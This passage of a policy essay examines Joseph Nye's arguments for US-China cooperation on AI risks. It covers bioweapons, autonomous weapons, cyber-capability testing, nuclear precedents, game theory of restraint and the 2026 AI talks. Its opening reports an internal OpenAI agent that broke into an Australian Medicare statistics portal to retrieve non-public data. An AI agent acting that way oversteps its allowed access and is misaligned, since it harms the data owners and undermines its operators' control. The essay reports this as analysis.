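An accident in June 2026, after Nye's death, illustrates the argument, although it involved a company rather than an army. OpenAI had assigned an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved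 public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach happened. It emailed an address for public tips, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the office of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. He later criticised the company's response, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

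Nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Australia, so no threat of retaliation could have prevented the breach. An agreed reporting system, the first item on Danzig's list, would have helped. The damage was slight, and the United States and Australia are allies. If a Chinese company's agent had broken into an American health agency, officials in Washington would have had to work out whether it was an accident or espionage, perhaps for weeks without hearing from the company.

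AI also fits awkwardly into Nye's category of ecological ties, which no government can cut. An AI agent travels through cables and servers that people run, and a government can block some of that traffic, as China does with Google and Facebook. This makes AI more like trade, where cutting the tie is costly but possible. A pathogen designed with AI, however, would spread like any other. In his 2021 column, Nye's own examples of ecological interdependence were still the climate and pandemics, and AI appeared among the shared dangers only where he quoted Danzig.

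### The dangers Nye listed in 2024

Nye's 2024 column began with the benefits of AI, which can sort through intelligence data, improve early warning of attacks and check computer code for weaknesses. But most of the column was about risks, and he thought engineered pathogens were among the most frightening.

He quoted a study by the research organisation RAND, which put the marginal cost of recreating a virus similar to smallpox at as little as $100,000 and the cost of developing a complex vaccine at over $1 billion. By these figures, defence can cost ten thousand times as much as attack. But the marginal cost is only the extra cost to someone who already has the laboratory and the skills. AI would increase the danger mainly by supplying skills an attacker lacks, which neither figure measures.

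Nye also explained why the old restraints on biological weapons might fail. When countries banned these weapons in 1972, most thought them useless because a disease could infect the attacker's own side. Synthetic biology, the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones, might produce a weapon that harms one group and spares another. And some terrorists want to kill as many people as possible. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used the nerve gas sarin in 1995, and Nye feared that a modern equivalent could use AI to develop a contagious virus. Washington and Beijing both have reason to keep such a virus from a cult, but each might suspect the other of working on a selective weapon.

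Nye noted that more than a decade of talks at the United Nations had produced no ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. The laws of war require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and according to Nye the Pentagon had long insisted on a human "in the loop", who approves each decision to fire. He thought this was impossible in some situations, such as defence against incoming missiles. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the link between drones and their operators, so the Ukrainians programmed the drones to make the final decision themselves.

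Nye therefore wanted a human "on the loop". The phrase usually describes a supervisor who can step in, but he meant people who write tight limits on what a weapon can do into its code. Those limits still work when the enemy jams the signal, but they depend on programmers foreseeing what the weapon will meet, which Danzig doubted they could do. In the CNAS report he had judged that keeping humans in the loop was of "little and declining benefit". Limits in the code also do not solve the problem of systems too opaque for their makers to predict.

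Nye mentioned cyberattack only briefly, warning that hostile AI could weaken cybersecurity. By 2026 each government had reason to worry about the other country's models. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find and exploit software flaws, ABC News reported. In July, British and American government testers examined the Chinese model Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot was due to let anyone download it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

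Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The result supports Danzig's worry about rivals with lower safety standards. It also means a model can be clearly behind in the contest and still endanger others. But the simulated network had no defenders, so the test does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-guarded company.

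The gap between the best open and closed models is also narrowing in cyber skills. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quoted the British testers' finding that leading open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models the testers gave as examples were all Chinese.

Nye only briefly mentioned machines that outsmart people. He wrote that some experts feared advanced AI would control humans, and that estimates of when it might arrive ranged from a few years to a few decades. He did not say how likely he thought such control was, but argued that the growing risks of existing AI deserved more attention in any case. Graham Allison, who attended the same meeting, was more openly uncertain. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, he wrote that nobody knew how likely the gravest risks were or what to do about them.

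### The Beijing talks

AI had also come up in spring 2024 at talks Nye chaired in Beijing, the Aspen group's sixth meeting in a decade with the Central Party School. These were track-two talks, in which citizens in touch with their governments speak only for themselves. Nye explained that people can sometimes speak more candidly in this setting because governments can disown the talks.

The participants compared the relationship to a football match in which two teams fight hard for the ball but stay inside the lines and do not kick each other. They identified seven areas where the countries might cooperate: climate change, public health, nuclear weapons, AI, trade, industrial overcapacity, and contacts between ordinary people. On climate, they wanted faster cuts in emissions. On health, they suggested studying how scientists from the two countries helped slow SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2014.

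AI came fourth. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed the previous autumn to start official talks on AI safety, but these had made little progress. Nye's group thought private talks were needed too, especially about military uses. Nye reported that a retired Chinese general thought arms control was unlikely but saw a big opportunity for the two sides to understand each other's concepts and doctrine, and what it means to keep humans in control. Nye later found little optimism about AI arms control at Aspen either, but he did not say whether he shared the pessimism.

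The general's proposal addresses a real problem. One army might use "human control" to mean that a person approves every shot, while another might mean that a person has chosen the area and the types of target in advance. If a drone then sank a ship near Taiwan, each government would need to know what the other meant by the phrase to judge whether the attack was ordered or resulted from a malfunction.

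The discussion of nuclear weapons went much the same way. The Chinese participants refused limits until their arsenal matched those of the United States and Russia, but they were willing to discuss doctrine and how to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

Some of the Chinese participants worried that the "guard rails" Americans wanted would work like seat belts that encourage a driver to speed, but most of those present thought avoiding a crash came first. The seat belt objection also applies to Danzig, since two armies that trust their arrangements for handling accidents might deploy risky systems sooner.

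### Nuclear precedents

Nye took his examples of rivals restraining a dangerous technology from nuclear weapons, a subject he had worked on in the Carter administration. He named the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, which now has 191 members, and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that countries use their civilian nuclear programmes only for peaceful purposes. He also cited a 1978 agreement in which the leading nuclear suppliers, despite the Cold War, promised to restrain exports of the most sensitive facilities and knowledge. In May 2025 he wrote in *Commentaries by Joseph S. Nye* that this system had discouraged the spread of nuclear weapons, "albeit haltingly and imperfectly".

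Nye wrote that these precedents suggested "some paths for AI", though the two technologies had "obvious differences". He did not explore those differences, some of which are important. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and can be measured by inspectors, while a trained AI model is a file that can be copied by anyone who has it. Advanced chips are closer to uranium, since they are physical objects that few companies can make, but the same chips can be used in a hospital or a weapons laboratory. Governments also controlled most nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI.

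The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated through the nuclear agreements to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, while keeping their own. The equivalent for AI would be for Washington and Beijing to work together to keep terrorists from getting the means to design a pathogen. American chip controls are different because one rival imposes them on the other. The precedents therefore support cooperation against engineered pathogens better than they support limits on the two countries' own military AI. Even this narrower cooperation would require a sacrifice from China, whose companies publish models that anyone can download.

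The timing of nuclear arms control is not encouraging either. Allison recalled that in 1945 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, recommended sharing control of the atomic bomb with the Soviet Union and Britain. The non-proliferation treaty came 23 years later, after both superpowers had built large arsenals.

In these essays, Nye did not propose a treaty limiting AI, an international agency to inspect AI companies, or a pause in building more powerful systems. He also did not suggest relaxing chip controls in return for Chinese restraint. He endorsed Danzig's general list without saying which measures should come first for AI. His one major conclusion from the Aspen meeting was that governments needed to move faster.

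## Can rivals cooperate on shared dangers while they compete?

Nye thought rivals could cooperate on shared dangers while they compete, and he gave four historical examples in his July 2020 essay for China-US Focus. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the United Nations campaign that eradicated smallpox. American and Chinese health authorities built close ties after the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, and worked together against Ebola in West Africa in 2014. The American and Chinese governments disagreed about climate at Copenhagen in 2009 but settled enough of their differences to reach the Paris agreement in 2015.

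Smallpox is the most striking case because the United States and the Soviet Union were such deep rivals. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958 and gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified effort from 1967. But neither superpower had to give up anything it wanted. While it cooperated against the disease, the Soviet government was also secretly developing smallpox as a weapon, and it continued even after signing the 1972 ban on biological weapons.

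SARS and Ebola were also natural threats. Chinese officials at first hid the extent of SARS, and China and the United States formed closer ties only after the damage. Ebola broke out far from both countries, so neither had to defend its own conduct. COVID-19 was a harder test, because it began in China and killed people in both countries while their leaders traded blame. Nye wrote that both governments had leaned towards short-term, zero-sum responses, and in 2024 he judged that both had handled the pandemic badly, despite the ties formed after SARS. A serious AI accident would probably look more like COVID-19 than Ebola, since it would start in a particular country, whose government might want to hide it.

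The Paris agreement is the closest of the four to AI, because cutting emissions can put a country's industries at a disadvantage. To address this, the agreement let each country choose its own target and set no penalty for missing it, and Trump later withdrew the United States. But carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product of making electricity, and solar panels can make electricity without it, whereas the ability that makes an AI system dangerous is often what makes it useful. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government defend its networks or break into someone else's. Nye's cases show that rivals can cooperate, but they are weak evidence that rivals will limit a technology because it is powerful.

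### Could China afford to stop talking about the climate?

In his 2021 essay, Nye dismissed the worry that China would practice linkage by making climate cooperation depend on concessions on other issues. He argued that China had too much to lose if Himalayan glaciers melted or Shanghai flooded, and noted that Xi had joined Biden's climate conference that spring despite a dispute over human rights.

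That September, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert. Beijing suspended the climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to restart them that November. Kerry went to Beijing for formal talks in July 2023, and in November the two countries issued a joint statement that supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030.

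Nye was wrong about what Beijing would do because he compared the wrong losses. China would lose a great deal from a much hotter climate, but very little from a few months without talks, since it could keep building solar farms in the meantime, and did so at a record rate. Suspending the talks therefore let China punish Washington with little harm to itself. Nye was closer to right about the longer run, since Beijing came back without getting the concessions on Taiwan it wanted.

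A year-long break in talks matters less for the climate than it would for an AI emergency. In August 2022 Beijing also cancelled several sets of military talks, just when the risk of an accident near Taiwan had risen. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If Beijing treated an AI hotline the same way, calls could go unanswered in the kind of crisis the governments had set it up to handle.

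### Objections from Washington and Beijing

Matthew Turpin, the former White House official who debated Nye at Brookings in 2023, argued that a cold war already existed and was the "least worst option". He took his definition from George Orwell, who wrote in 1945 that atomic weapons would make their owners unconquerable and so push their rivalry into other fields. Turpin called it "magical thinking" to expect talks to resolve the conflict, because the Chinese Communist Party saw American values as a threat to its rule.

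Turpin's idea of a cold war still leaves room for cooperation, though. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had limited their contest and sought some stability. Nye's own example of cooperation, on smallpox, comes from that period. Turpin differed from Nye more over where the rivalry should lead. He noted that one side had capitulated in the last cold war and thought it reasonable to expect that this one could end the same way. If China's leaders believe that Washington wants them to capitulate, they have good reason to suspect that any American proposal for restraint is a trap.

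Jessica Chen Weiss, a China scholar on the same panel, said she could accept the phrase "cold war" if it meant informal rules of the road, but that most people used it to shut down diplomacy. She also doubted that Americans, having survived a series of near misses with the Soviet Union, should count on surviving another. In her view, diplomacy is part of deterrence because a threat to act if China does something works only if Beijing also believes that Washington will hold back if China does not.

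Nye cited his four phases against Beckley's "enduring rivals", and also complained that Beckley's article was "all either or", with no middle. Beckley could be right about the rivalry without refuting Nye on shared dangers, since the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the smallpox campaign and remained rivals throughout it.

The Chinese participants in Nye's 2024 talks who compared guard rails to seat belts worried instead that such measures would encourage more American patrols near China's coast. If a hotline makes a collision less dangerous, Washington may feel free to send more ships and aircraft, and Beijing objects to the patrols themselves. Fear of an accident can also make the Americans more cautious, so China would give up some leverage by helping to remove that fear.

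The objection that safety measures encourage recklessness holds only if the extra recklessness does more harm than the measures prevent. Seat belts, for example, save lives overall. The objection also applies better to patrols, which Washington can choose to reduce, than to an AI system that malfunctions without anyone's orders. Beijing has since become more willing to accept guard rails. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

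### When does restraint pay?

A government that cares about absolute gains considers only how well its own country does, while one that cares about relative gains also compares its country with a rival. A government concerned with relative gains might turn down a deal that made both countries richer if the rival gained more. Critics of cooperation with China often argue that great powers care about relative gains.

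The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. Each country decides whether to hold back from a dangerous kind of AI or race to build it. Both start with 20 points. If only one country races, it gains 3 points and the other loses 3. If either country races, both also lose 12 points because of the danger. The American score comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
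|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 20, 20 | 5, 11 |
| **United States races** | 11, 5 | 8, 8 |

If Washington expects China to hold back and cares only about its own score, it should hold back too, because holding back scores 20 and racing alone scores 11. If it also cares about its relative position and subtracts half of China's score from its own, holding back scores 20 − 10 = 10 and racing alone scores 11 − 2.5 = 8.5, so it should still hold back.

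The result depends on the size of the shared loss. If each country lost only 6 points to the danger, racing alone would leave the United States with 17 and China with 11. The competitive government would now race, since 17 − 5.5 = 11.5, which is more than 10. If *w* is the weight a government gives to its rival's score, restraint is the better choice when the shared loss is greater than 3(1 + *w*)/(1 − *w*). The loss has to exceed 3 points for a government with no interest in its rival's score, and 9 for one that gives it a weight of a half. At a weight of 1, no loss is large enough, because an equal loss leaves the gap between the countries unchanged. Nye's argument therefore holds only if governments care about more than the gap.

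The size of the prize also matters. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". If a government that raced alone gained 10 points and its rival lost 10, the competitive government would hold back only if the shared loss exceeded 30 points.

The right-hand column shows a further difficulty. If China races, the United States does better by racing too, because 8 is better than 5. Both countries racing is therefore a stable outcome, as is both holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), argued that competition over AI resembles a stag hunt more than a race, and that part of the "stag" is avoiding mistakes such as overestimating the threat from the other side.

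Martin and Kelly (2026) went further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, concluding that mutual restraint on frontier AI (the most capable systems) is the rational choice for each state. In the table, that is true only if the shared loss is large enough and each government expects the other to hold back. Neither condition is certain, since experts disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is.

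### What verification adds

A government rarely knows what its rival will do, so it has to estimate the odds. With the numbers in the table, a government that cares only about its own score should hold back if it sees more than a 25 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. The competitive government needs that chance to be above 75 percent. Trust is unlikely to make Washington or Beijing that confident, but inspections might. Wagman (2026) similarly argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She proposed shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust. Detecting cheating early also makes it less rewarding, because the other country can respond before it falls far behind.

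Whether inspectors could do this for AI is in dispute. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, called meaningful verification almost impossible. Their article, for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, points out that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see. (They acknowledge that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

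Dodge and Hochberg argued that China wants AI arms control for two reasons: it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will make American companies comply, and it is behind, so it gains from anything that slows the leader. They cited Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms treaties, and concluded that the United States should go as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and talent.

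The history is a good reason to refuse an agreement that nobody can check, but a weaker reason to refuse every agreement. The United States can benefit from a deal even if China wants it for its own advantage, as with smallpox. The legal brief example shows that inspectors would struggle to control how people use a model. Training the most capable models is easier to observe because it takes large data centres full of advanced chips, although better methods can reduce the number needed. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires Washington to know where the chips are and who is using them. They report that China is getting access to chips through false paperwork and rented computing power, which is a problem for export controls as well as arms control.

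Their second reason also works only if China can cheat. A limit that both countries obeyed would leave China behind for as long as it lasted. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that Beijing will not accept a deal to slow AI if it puts China permanently in second place. He thought Washington should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade. This would be linkage again, this time by the United States, and China could respond by suspending talks, as it did in 2022. An essay in Lawfare suggests that a deal would be easier if the two countries were level. It argues that a truce in a race for a powerful military technology makes more sense the closer the race is, because the truce would preserve the existing balance of power.

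### The official AI talks

Official talks have been much less ambitious than any of these proposals. Biden and Xi agreed to the talks in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The principle was clear, but the agreement included no way to check whether either country kept to it. It also did not cover AI systems that analyse intelligence or recommend targets, which could mislead the person making the decision.

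Trump's meeting with Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 was mainly about a trade truce. China's account named AI as a promising area for cooperation, but the leaders did not set up talks. In Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to do so, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Analysts then disagreed about the talks' aims. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The Brookings Institution's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* questioned that goal.

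The first session took place in New York in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. The Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. It was also the first AI dialogue under Trump's administration, two years after the Geneva meeting.

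Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Both governments confirmed that they would hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Trump administration called the subject "super intelligence", its preferred term, while Beijing's statements used "AI".

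These are promises to communicate. Lonergan pointed out that they do not restrain either country's AI, change the balance between the two countries, or provide for enforcement or verification. She classed them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They are close to the reporting system Danzig wanted, but governments can only report what they know. In a case like OpenAI's Medicare breach, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not help until the company told Washington.

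On 11 November Bessent described a coming dialogue in Shenzhen at which the US and China would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there eight days later. Neither Bessent's interview afterwards nor China's official report of the meeting mentioned a completed round of the dialogue or a working channel.

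Bessent did announce something new when he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But in the same interview he said the agreement covered only "major" military operations. That narrower rule might allow thousands of drones to choose their own targets once a general had approved the attack.

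China's account was vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it did not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. For now, the pledge is an American announcement of a shared principle, and it is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, whose wording both governments had agreed on.

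Trade disputes could also disrupt the AI talks, which began inside the trade consultations. The tariff truce was still unsettled after Shenzhen, and Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. China's foreign ministry has described the AI dialogue as integral to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Beijing could use those words to justify suspending the dialogue if it considered new tariffs or chip controls unfair.

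Research ties may be harder to break than official ones. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that climate cooperation shrank in Trump's first term because it depended on support from political leaders. Joint research on governing AI has survived his second term, it argues, because universities and private foundations can sustain it. Researchers can work out how to test a dangerous model or define human control, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.
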